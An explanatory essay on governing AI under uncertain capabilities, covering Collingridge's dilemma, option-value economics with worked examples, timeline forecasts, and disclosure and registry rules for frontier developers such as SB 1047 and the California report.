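# Keeping policy options open when future AI capabilities are uncertain: transparency rules and adaptive regulation

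## What does it mean to keep policy options open, and why is AI a hard case?

Keeping policy options open is a strategy for governing a technology before anyone knows what it will be able to do. The government delays strict limits on the companies building the technology, requires them to disclose what they know about its risks, and uses the time to hire the staff and pass the laws it would need if those risks proved serious. California, New York and the European Union have all adopted disclosure rules for developers of the most advanced AI, and several lawyers and policy analysts now treat such rules as part of this strategy. The problem the strategy addresses is older than AI, and people who study technology usually trace it to one book.

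### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that society can easily change a technology while it is young, but knows too little about its harms at that stage to say what should change. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

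His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed or used, but it could not foresee air pollution, leaded petrol or the drain on oil. The harms are now well known, but changing the car is a huge undertaking. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributes this difficulty to technologies growing dependent on one another, so that changing one means changing many. Political resistance also grows as a technology spreads, because firms and users gain a stake in it and oppose controls that would leave them worse off.

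Collingridge thought trying to predict better was hopeless. He instead favoured decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it at little expense. He regarded this as equivalent to keeping future options open, and he admitted that flexibility is usually expensive.

Croy raised two objections to Collingridge's argument. First, if nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have worked out what it would cost to monitor it, so a decision-maker cannot tell how much to spend on flexibility. Second, the number of open options means little, because every decision closes some and opens others. The number of *desirable* options matters, but identifying them takes some ability to predict, which Collingridge had ruled out. Croy's response was that most technologies allow some prediction, with more or less confidence, so the choice is not between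 total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. This seems right, and it means for AI policy that a government cannot keep every option open and must choose which to keep based on a guess about the future.

Collingridge was mainly advising people who choose between technologies. Genus and Stirling give the example of a system made of many small units, which leaves more room to change course than one made of a few very large units. In AI policy, the advice extends to laws, which also become harder to change as they age. Dean Ball, who worked on the White House's AI Action Plan, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that regulation is path dependent, in that each rule locks in the assumptions of particular people at a particular moment, and those assumptions often turn out wrong in ways that were hard to foresee. Acting early therefore does not escape the dilemma, because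 an early rule can become as hard to change as the technology it governs.

### Why AI is among the harder cases

Some technological risks have been managed well, so the dilemma does not hold in its strongest form, which would make all control of technology hopeless. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, distinguishes knowledge, which means understanding a risk well enough to choose a response, from control, which means having the legal, political and technical means to carry it out. In some cases good knowledge made the difference. New engines and factories still emitted pollutants that scientists already understood, and regulators caught up with them, though late. The risks of nuclear power and civil aviation were much less well understood, because the accidents that matter are rare and have complex causes, but control was strong. A limited number of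 competent organisations ran the systems, engineers could build in layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle.

The article places AI in one of its difficult groups, weakly defined technologies, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology. One name covers many different capabilities, and the risks depend heavily on what people do with them. A rule that defines its scope by the name can therefore easily restrict harmless activity and miss dangerous activity.

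AI developers also lack some of the knowledge that a car maker has about a new car. In *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, Macgillivray (2024) gives the example of a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. Successive AI models did no better than chance, then became much better, and no one could have predicted when the jump would come. He says that more important capabilities, such as helping to design a bioweapon, might likewise appear in the next set of models, several generations later, or never.

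Control is harder to judge. Few organisations build the largest AI models, which helps, as it does with nuclear power. Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate in *Radical Optionality* that the Biden administration's proposed federal reporting rule would have applied to about five companies. But development may not stay this concentrated. Macgillivray noted that building a modern model from scratch cost upwards of $100 million, while the team behind the Vicuna model spent $300 adapting a public one and claimed results not far below the leading systems of the day. Nobody knew how far that kind of cheap development could go. AI might end up as widespread as encryption software or as closely held as nuclear weapons, and a law written for a handful of giant firms would work badly if cheap models spread everywhere.

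### The pacing problem

Speed is a separate difficulty from Collingridge's dilemma, which concerns what a government knows and what it can still change. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls it the pacing problem, where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and ...". Even a legislature that knew exactly what to do would face this problem, because bills take months or years, agencies then write detailed rules, and courts hear challenges to them. Meanwhile, some problems fall under outdated rules or none at all.

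California's SB 1047 shows how quickly a legal definition can become outdated. The legislature passed this AI safety bill in the summer of 2024, but the governor vetoed it. As Winter and Bullock recount, the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. That figure leaves out any earlier experiments, so the true gap is smaller than it looks. Still, the cutoff would have missed a model of the kind the bill was meant to cover, and changing it would have taken a new bill.

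The lag is worse for AI for two more reasons. Engineers at some leading laboratories report that current models write most of the code for the next ones, so AI progress may speed itself up in a way that lawmaking does not. Institutions also tend to misread steady exponential growth. Winter and Bullock give the example of the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade kept forecasting that solar power would level off or decline, even as the industry grew by roughly 25% a year.

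### How wide the uncertainty is

Forecasts of when AI will match skilled people range from the late 2020s to beyond mid-century. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is near the early end. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By this he means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought its dates slightly closer again.

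The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, gets much later dates. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, said 2047. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

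These dates are for different milestones, which explains some of the gap of more than twenty years. An automated coder could arrive long before a system that outperforms lawyers, accountants and all other desk workers. The 2050 figure is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert puts the chance of that at 80%. Taken at face value, the two numbers together imply about a 40% chance by 2050. Ball's own guess is that AI that would force a rethinking of most institutions will arrive between 2029 and 2035, though he would not be at all surprised if it came much later.

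In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. This suggests that a government would remove only part of the uncertainty by finding the best expert and planning around that person's forecast, because even the best expert would probably give a wide range of dates.

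Both the size and the date of the change are uncertain. On average, the panel's experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture, and 11% to that of the rise of humans. That leaves about a 30% chance of a smaller impact. A policy suited to one of these outcomes could make no sense in another.

Over short periods the same forecasters have been too cautious. In late 2025 the institute asked what share of problems the best AI system would solve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. The median expert said 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is a large jump, but it rests on very few problems. As a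 reader noted in a comment under the post, the set had only 15. When the survey went out, the best models had solved one each, and four of them had solved three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five.

AI again improved faster than experts expected in spring 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long a human expert would need. When the institute opened its survey on 20 April, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still running, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The median expert had forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year. This suggests that a government should not count on experts to give it much warning of the next jump. It does not prove that 2050 is too late a date for AGI, since AI can improve on benchmarks without becoming equally better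 at doing whole jobs.

### Three decisions that often get merged

Policy optionality is a government's practical ability to choose among several responses later, including doing nothing. A legislature can always pass a law in theory, but a government without the legal power to demand a safety test, or without engineers who understand one, has fewer choices in practice. Option value is what a government gains by keeping a choice open until it knows more, compared with committing now.

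The phrase "radical optionality" is recent. Mackenzie Arnold, director of US policy at the Institute for Law & AI, used it as the title of a talk at Harvard in April 2025. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement, *Radical Optionality* (2025), presents it as an alternative to both doing nothing for lack of knowledge and regulating immediately. His colleagues Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock developed the idea in an April 2026 essay, which urges governments to avoid overregulation for now while spending heavily on preparation. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, has since drawn on their essay to argue for policies that work whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

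Arguments about AI regulation often run together three separate decisions: to gain information, to gain the ability to act, and to act.

**Gaining information** can mean imposing either of two legal duties. A *transparency requirement* obliges a company to publish information, while a *reporting requirement* obliges it to give information to a government body, usually in confidence. Publication lets academics, rival firms and campaigners check a company's claims, but it is poorly suited to trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Confidential reports can include more detail, but only officials can examine them. Most of these laws centre on the *safety framework*, a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Several companies were publishing these documents voluntarily before any law required it.

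The duties generally fall on *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each law sets its own test for who counts. A common test is a *compute threshold*, a cutoff based on the number of calculations, such as multiplying two numbers, used to train a model. Macgillivray cites estimates of about 3 × 10^23 calculations for GPT-3 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so a threshold of 10^26 is nearly five times the estimate for GPT-4. A compute threshold is easy to state and check, but it doesn't directly measure what a model can do.

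**Gaining the ability to act** means hiring people with technical skill, setting up secure ways to handle sensitive material, and passing laws that give an agency powers it may not need yet. A government can have information without this ability, or the reverse. Winter and Bullock think most US states could not securely process detailed confidential reports, and an agency with broad powers but no reports would lack the information to use those powers well.

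The strongest form of **acting** is *hard intervention*, a rule that restricts what developers may build or release. Examples include bans, mandatory pauses, and licences that a company must obtain before it trains or sells a model.

Some people doubt that these decisions stay separate in practice. Bullock (2026), in a shorter piece for the newsletter *AI Frontiers*, concedes that a libertarian may view the plan as handing the government a hammer and trusting it not to see nails everywhere. He admits he cannot rule out abuse of new powers, but expects companies would still prefer a competent regulator to a panicked one. A commenter on the piece liked that it separated building the capacity to act from deciding when to use it, and thought the second decision would be harder.

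## When is it worth waiting before imposing hard rules?

Economists studying undeveloped land in the 1970s worked out that waiting has value when an action is hard to undo, its consequences are uncertain, and useful information will arrive in time to change the decision. If any of these conditions is missing, a government that waits mostly loses time.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the choice between developing a piece of land and preserving it. Development is permanent, while a government that preserves the land this year can still develop it next year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developing now brings in 10 this year. After that, the development will either gain 60 or lose 40, with equal chances, and everyone will know which by next year. The average later effect is a gain of 10. A planner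 who works only with averages expects 20 from developing now and 10 from developing next year, so she develops now.

She forgets that she does not have to develop next year. If she waits, she can develop after good news and leave the land alone after bad news, so waiting is worth half of 60, or 30. Economists call the 20 she left out the *quasi-option value* of preserving the land.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the model in a form that gives a simple rule. Let *B* be the gain from developing in the first period, *p* the chance of good news, and *L* the loss if the news is bad. Developing at once is right only if

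*B* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

In the example, *B* is 10 and the right-hand side is 0.5 × 40 = 20, so the planner should wait. If the first year's gain were 25, she should go ahead, even though development is permanent. The possible gain of 60 does not appear in the rule because she can still collect it after waiting, so waiting helps her only by avoiding the bad outcome.

The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year and named it the irreversibility effect. Both results assume that the information will come. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if nothing can resolve the ignorance.

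Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, applied related reasoning to firms. A company that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, the right but not the duty to buy a share at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the company may do better to wait even if it expects the factory to be profitable. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, examines this point for both investments and ecosystems.

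The two kinds of option value differ slightly. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* splits the value for firms into the value of new information and the value of postponing. The value of postponing would exist even without uncertainty, for example if a factory were cheaper to build next year. Similarly, a government might delay a licensing scheme for AI because methods for testing models will be better in two years, and it would get that benefit whether or not it required disclosure. But it would gain from new information only if someone collected it.

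### Harm and regulation can both be permanent

Preserving option value means avoiding actions that are hard to undo. This is a reason to restrict a dangerous AI model until more is known if its spread would be permanent, but a reason to hold off on regulation if the rules would be permanent.

Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that irreversible environmental damage can justify stricter policy than would otherwise be best, while sunk costs and political inflexibility can justify more lenient policy. He adds that the second effect is often larger. That finding comes from environmental problems, so it is weak evidence about AI, whose worst harms might arrive all at once.

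Regulation can do lasting damage in at least two ways. Some rules become useless. Winter and Bullock's example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Other rules keep working but do more harm than good. Winter and Bullock argue that excessive regulation held back nuclear energy, a cheap and clean source of power, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result. Such deaths are harder to see than deaths in an accident.

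The cost cutoff in California's SB 1047 looked outdated within months, and a rule that did become law may be becoming outdated too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This made sense while companies improved their models mainly by *pretraining*, in which a model learns from a large body of text, because more computation gave fairly predictable improvements. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that companies were turning to "reasoning" systems, which gain ability by doing more computation while they answer. A cutoff based on training may then miss much of what makes a system capable. The Act also refers to "models", whereas more of the risk may come from "systems" and "agents" built around them. Caputo acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether pretraining was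 running out, and the Act lets the European Commission update its tests. Still, lawmakers chose a reasonable measure, and its weaknesses were visible before the duties on these models took effect.

### How fast should a society adopt AI?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly a society should adopt a technology such as generative AI. Every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one, which improves faster but may be harmful. If it is harmful, a "disaster" reveals this at a random date and damages every sector then using the technology, in proportion to how capable it has become. Some sectors can switch back to the old technology, but others cannot. Schools might be unable to, for example, because it may be impossible to remove language models once they are in use throughout secondary education, even if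 they clearly harm learning.

Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best plan is therefore to adopt AI gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that the technology is harmful and an average of 20 years before the harm appears. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and damage in a sector is one to five times its output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. With these numbers, their formula gives no adoption for roughly the first 18 years, by which time the estimated chance of disaster has fallen to about 9%.

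If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. In the model, faster improvement calls for slower adoption for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a disaster would be worse. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of it. This result holds only where the damage would exceed the benefits. In sectors with smaller damage, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

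Without regulation, firms in this model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but setting it requires detailed knowledge of the harms. A cruder remedy, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and bars the riskiest sectors from using it until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind is better than no regulation if firms in every sector bear less than the full damage.

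Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about how people learn of harm and often gets the opposite result. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence of harm arrives with time, no matter how few sectors use the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". In Gans's model, people discover the harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

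Another invented example shows how his argument works. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 35% chance that it also does damage of 3 in each. Results in the second period count 90% as much as results in the first. The expected return in one period is 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05, so a planner who could learn nothing would not adopt. But if one period of full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, and adoption can be reversed, the planner loses 0.05 on average in the first period and then has a 65% chance of a safe benefit of 1 in the second, which is worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585 today. The expected total is 0.535, so she should adopt fully from the start even though she expects a loss in the first period.

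If adoption is irreversible, the planner should adopt only partly, at about 46% in this case, because each additional use teaches her something but might also cause damage she cannot undo. A more optimistic planner, who would otherwise adopt fully, should also slow down if she cannot reverse the decision. Irreversibility therefore matters in Gans's model too, but it is not always a reason to delay.

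### What can a laboratory find out?

Which model fits AI depends mainly on how people learn about its harms. Fisher and Hanemann faced the same question about land development. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought the forest was the more typical case. They also noted that, even where only development produces information, the right amount depends on how quickly further development stops revealing anything new. If a small trial reveals nearly everything, there is no reason to develop more just to learn.

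Before giving outsiders access to a model, a laboratory can test whether it gives useful help with designing a pathogen. The model's effect on employment is much harder to test because it depends on how millions of people and firms respond. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short term but changes behaviour more broadly once it is in use. Delaying release while tests run therefore makes more sense for biological weapons than for job losses. For many risks, release to a small group of users might be enough.

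Neither model directly supports delaying regulation. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting to learn means holding back the technology, whereas policy optionality means holding back the rules while the technology advances. Gans's argument is closer, but his strongest case for rapid adoption assumes that a government can stop using a harmful technology as soon as it discovers the harm. Neither model includes rules that are hard to repeal, and the difficulty of repeal is the main reason for caution about regulating early.

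In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans also finds that measures taken after harm appears, especially making companies liable for it, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability is less reassuring when the harm could exceed everything the company owns.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the government's ability to act in time. There is a 10% chance that a severe risk is real, and if it is, it will cause harm of 200 unless the government restricts the technology. The expected harm from doing nothing is therefore 20. Restricting now costs 10 and prevents the harm. Restricting later also prevents the harm but costs only 6, because the government can target the actual problem. Disclosure rules, which make the risk visible, cost 0.5.

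Let *q* be the chance that, if the risk is real, the government sees it and acts in time. The expected cost of waiting is

0.5 + 0.1 × [6*q* + 200(1 − *q*)] = 20.5 − 19.4*q*

Waiting is cheaper than restricting now only if this comes to less than 10, which requires *q* to be above about 0.54.

That is harder to reach than it may sound, because the government has to detect the risk, decide to respond, and put the response into effect before the harm occurs. If it has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, given success at the earlier ones, *q* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If it is a little worse at deciding and slower to act, *q* drops to about 50%, and waiting becomes the worse choice.

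| Detect × decide × act | *q* | Expected cost of waiting | Compared with restricting now (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 1.1 | Much cheaper |
| 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.73 | 6.4 | Cheaper |
| 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.50 | 10.7 | Slightly dearer |
| Any step at 0 | 0 | 20.5 | Twice as dear |

In the bottom row, the government pays for disclosure and still suffers the full expected harm, so it is slightly worse off than if it had done nothing. Disclosure is better than doing nothing once *q* exceeds about 0.03, but the government must be far more capable for disclosure to be a good substitute for restriction.

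The government may also restrict a technology that turns out to be safe. If it does this in a fraction *f* of the cases where there is no real risk, the cost of waiting rises by 0.9 × 6 × *f*, or 5.4*f*. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the extra cost is about 1.1, which raises the total from 6.4 to 7.4 for a government with a 73% chance of acting in time. The level of *q* at which waiting breaks even rises from 0.54 to 0.60. This change is modest only if a mistaken restriction costs no more than a justified one. If the mistaken rule is hard to repeal and ends up costing 20, the same false-alarm rate adds 3.6, which brings the total to almost exactly 10 and removes the advantage of waiting.

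The comparison also treats the early restriction as permanent. Suppose instead that the government could repeal the rule after learning that the technology was safe, so that an unnecessary restriction cost only 4. The expected cost of restricting now would then be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, which is less than the 6.4 for waiting. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on early rules being hard to repeal.

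If the possible harm is 2,000 instead of 200, waiting is better only if *q* exceeds about 0.955, which requires the government to succeed roughly 98.5% of the time at each of the three steps. The possibility of such large harms is the strongest argument for early restriction. Some scholars go further and claim that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit.

Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it settles AI policy. Restrictions in democracies might not reduce the overall risk, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. Powerful AI might also help prevent other catastrophes, such as a pandemic. In the example, if restricting now prevents only half of the original harm of 200, its expected cost rises from 10 to 20, the same as doing nothing. The expected cost of waiting also rises if a later restriction also prevents only half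 of the harm, but for the government with a 73% chance of acting in time it is 13.6, so waiting is again the better choice.

The figure of 0.5 for disclosure might be too low. When a government keeps all its options open, companies may invest less because they think strict rules could arrive at any time, even if those rules never come. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

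### Events that end the wait

The example assumes that a late restriction still works. Some events can make that untrue, and for AI the most important involve a model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that a computer needs to run the model.

**Open release** means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. If the public can use a model only through the developer's service, the developer can add safeguards, block a user or shut the model down. It cannot do any of this to copies on other people's computers, and anyone with enough skill can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. A later ban might slow the model's spread, but it could not recover the copies. Open release also benefits outside researchers, who can study the model, and small companies, which can build on it. The loss of control hardly matters for most models, but it does matter when a model has a dangerous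 ability that nobody noticed before release.

**Theft of weights** has a similar effect, but the public may see no change, because the thief may keep the model secret and the developer can still control its own service. Law offers limited protection. Caputo recounts that the Biden administration banned exports of closed model weights to US adversaries in early 2025, but an export ban mainly restrains companies that intend to obey it. The government also cannot plan around a date, because weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, which may be long before a model is released.

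**Dependence on deployed systems** builds up slowly. A hospital that adopts an AI system may stop training staff to work without it, and other organisations may then build services that rely on it. The government could still order the system's removal, but removal would become more expensive each year. This is the kind of irreversibility Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind, and it is a matter of degree. In the example, the cost of restricting later might rise from 6 to 10 and then well beyond.

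### How long is the wait?

A government can wait to restrict a dangerous ability only for roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones. Companies that keep their model weights private have usually reached new levels of ability first, and developers who publish their weights have followed. Once an open model has the ability, restricting closed models no longer keeps it from people who would misuse it.

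The lag can be only a few months. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek published the weights of the model that SB 1047's cutoff would have missed, which scored about as well as o1 on mathematics and coding tests. One pair of models does not establish an average, and the lag varies over time and between abilities. A government would have to keep measuring the lag for the particular abilities it feared, because a general ranking of models could be misleading.

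This example assumes, for illustration, that the average lag is four months and that the open model is equally likely to arrive in any month, given that it has not arrived already. The chance that the government still has time after *n* months is then e^(−*n*/4). The chances of detecting the risk and deciding to respond stay at 90% each. If the response takes one month, the chance of being in time is 78%, and waiting has an expected cost of 8.3. If it takes two months, the chance falls to 61% and the expected cost rises to 11.0, which is higher than the cost of restricting now. At six months, the expected cost is 17.0.

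The break-even point is about seven weeks. With an average lag of a year, it would be nearly five months. Legislatures seldom pass a contested law that quickly, so a government that plans to wait needs legal powers and staff in place beforehand, and it must set any trigger early enough to respond in time.

The time available to respond starts when a closed model first gains the ability, not when the public hears about it. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so disclosure rules that cover unreleased models could give the government more time. The government might still be unable to prevent an open release, especially if the developer is in another country.

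A government could, however, use the time to make the release less harmful, for instance by having companies repair vulnerable software. Gans argues that the more a government invests in reducing harm, the less it needs to learn to avoid harm. In the worked example, defences that cut the possible harm from 200 to 100 would lower the break-even value of *q* from 0.54 to about 0.05, before counting their cost.

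## Why do many argue that visibility should come before hard intervention?

A government gains nothing by waiting to respond to a risk it cannot detect. Most arguments for requiring disclosure before deciding on restrictions start from this point. Under the early proposals for AI, governments would only study what was already public, while later proposals included laws requiring companies to report.

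### From watching to compulsory reports

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, complained that AI kept surprising governments. Companies had widely deployed facial recognition before officials were ready, even though researchers had been publishing their progress for years. When governments wanted information, they usually convened a group of experts, which was slow and revealed little about how AI was changing.

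Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure AI systems themselves, and to do so regularly. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested several companies' facial recognition systems and found that they worked better for some genders and skin types than for others. IBM updated its system in response. The next year NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred systems and also found large differences between groups. These audits were occasional. Continuous measurement could alert officials to trends, such as AI tools for attacking computers improving much faster than tools for defending them.

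The proposal required no new powers over companies, because officials would study products already on the market and published research. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such monitoring, governments would be caught unprepared and respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They also recognized that their idea could fail if a government set up a measurement office whose results never reached the people making decisions. They therefore advised starting with small projects that met a clear need in some part of government.

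By 2023 public information no longer seemed enough. After ChatGPT appeared, the White House called an urgent meeting with the heads of AI companies, but officials knew only what those companies had chosen to tell them. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4 be required to register them with a secure government office. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself.

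Hadfield and colleagues presented registration as a simple first step that need not bring any other duties. But they also wanted to make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, and to remove models from the registry if their developers gave false information. The government could then take a model off the market, so the registry would be closer to a licence than to a duty to publish. The main difference is that a developer would register by disclosing facts, whereas a licence usually requires proof that a product meets some standard. Hadfield and colleagues described registration as a foundation for licensing, if licensing became necessary.

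*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fuller version of the plan, in which developers would report a model before deploying it publicly. That timing would miss models that a company was still using only internally.

### "Trust but verify" in California

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, California's governor asked three experts, including Cuéllar, to advise the state on AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the resulting advice without supporting or opposing any bill. It proposed a principle of "trust but verify", under which the state should use developers' expertise, because they know the most about their models, but independent people must be able to check developers' claims.

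Much of the support for putting visibility first comes from history. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled the course of global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have given policymakers better evidence in time to use it.

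The tobacco case is better evidence for checking companies' claims than for disclosure alone. Independent studies had publicly linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, but the first US regulation came in 1966 and required only a one-line warning on the packet, because the industry had lobbied against anything stronger. Bommasani and colleagues accept that good public evidence did not lead to a quick response, and call transparency necessary but insufficient. Some commenters on their draft thought the comparison unfair, since many AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models.

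### How much evidence is enough?

The International AI Safety Report of 2025, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on little evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for more, a sudden jump in AI's abilities may leave it unprepared.

The dilemma is harder for some risks than for others. By 2025 there was clear evidence that people were using AI for scams and fake intimate images. Evidence on biological attacks, loss of control and large-scale job losses was growing but disputed. Some experts thought these risks were decades away, while others thought they could cause society-wide harm within months.

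Bommasani and colleagues recommend what they call *evidence-generating policy*, meaning rules that produce the information later rules will need. Publication duties are one example. Another is legal protection for outside researchers who do safety testing, which many companies' terms of service forbid without permission. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for such protection. A third example is a system for reporting harms after release, like those for vaccine side effects. It can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, although people often fail to file reports even when the law requires them to.

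They also argue that observed harm is not the only kind of evidence. People can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. Britain's Stern Review used economic models to estimate that failing to address climate change could cost 5% of GDP a year, and perhaps 20%, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%.

Demanding more evidence can also be a way to avoid acting. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that governments will neglect some risks if they need too much proof before regulating, and that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. The tobacco industry used this tactic effectively, and one of its executives wrote that "doubt is our product". Casper et al. cite an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz titled "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst".

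Both sides want rules that produce evidence, but they disagree about what a government may do before the evidence arrives. It seems reasonable to require less proof for a measure that is cheap and easy to reverse than for one that is expensive and permanent. A plausible risk would then be enough to justify disclosure, while restrictions would need stronger evidence. A company could still delay action by accepting disclosure and then disputing every finding. The government would be in a stronger position if it had said in advance which findings would lead it to act.

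Companies also control much of the evidence that governments are waiting for. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. The next month Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues used both reports to show that the evidence of risk had grown, but the companies had published both voluntarily. A government that relies on such reports could lose its best evidence if companies stop publishing them as the findings become more embarrassing.

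### Winter and Bullock's argument

The fullest case for visibility first is the essay Winter and Bullock published in April 2026. It rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop *transformative AI* within ten years, meaning AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows with any confidence what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how society should handle them.
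3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

They conclude that governments should gather information and build capacity now, and avoid overregulation for the time being.

The first two assumptions are fairly safe. On average, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave about a one in three chance of a change at least as large as the one agriculture brought by 2040, and even a much lower chance would be a real possibility.

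Winter and Bullock defend the third by analogy with nuclear weapons, which almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy. A libertarian could reply that the government can ban making weapons with AI without overseeing AI developers in general. A better example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock point out that a company could probably have released a similar model without warning and broken no law, even though the release might have done serious damage. So existing law leaves at least one important gap.

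The fourth assumption is a good reason to start building institutions now, but it does not show that governments should delay restrictions. If the institutions take five years to build and the technology arrives in two, the government will not be ready to respond. The case for delay also depends on the assumption that restricting AI now would do more harm than waiting. Winter and Bullock support this by arguing that governments predict technology badly, that rules are hard to change, and that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They call the last of these a rough heuristic, and it has little bearing on regulation. As they note, some of those benefits depended on government action, such as the international agreement that limited the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

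Advocates of putting visibility first also argue that a treaty banning frontier AI development has no realistic chance of passing soon, so people who want one should support disclosure in the meantime. This argument holds only if a disclosure law does not make a stronger law less likely.

#### Is the burden negligible?

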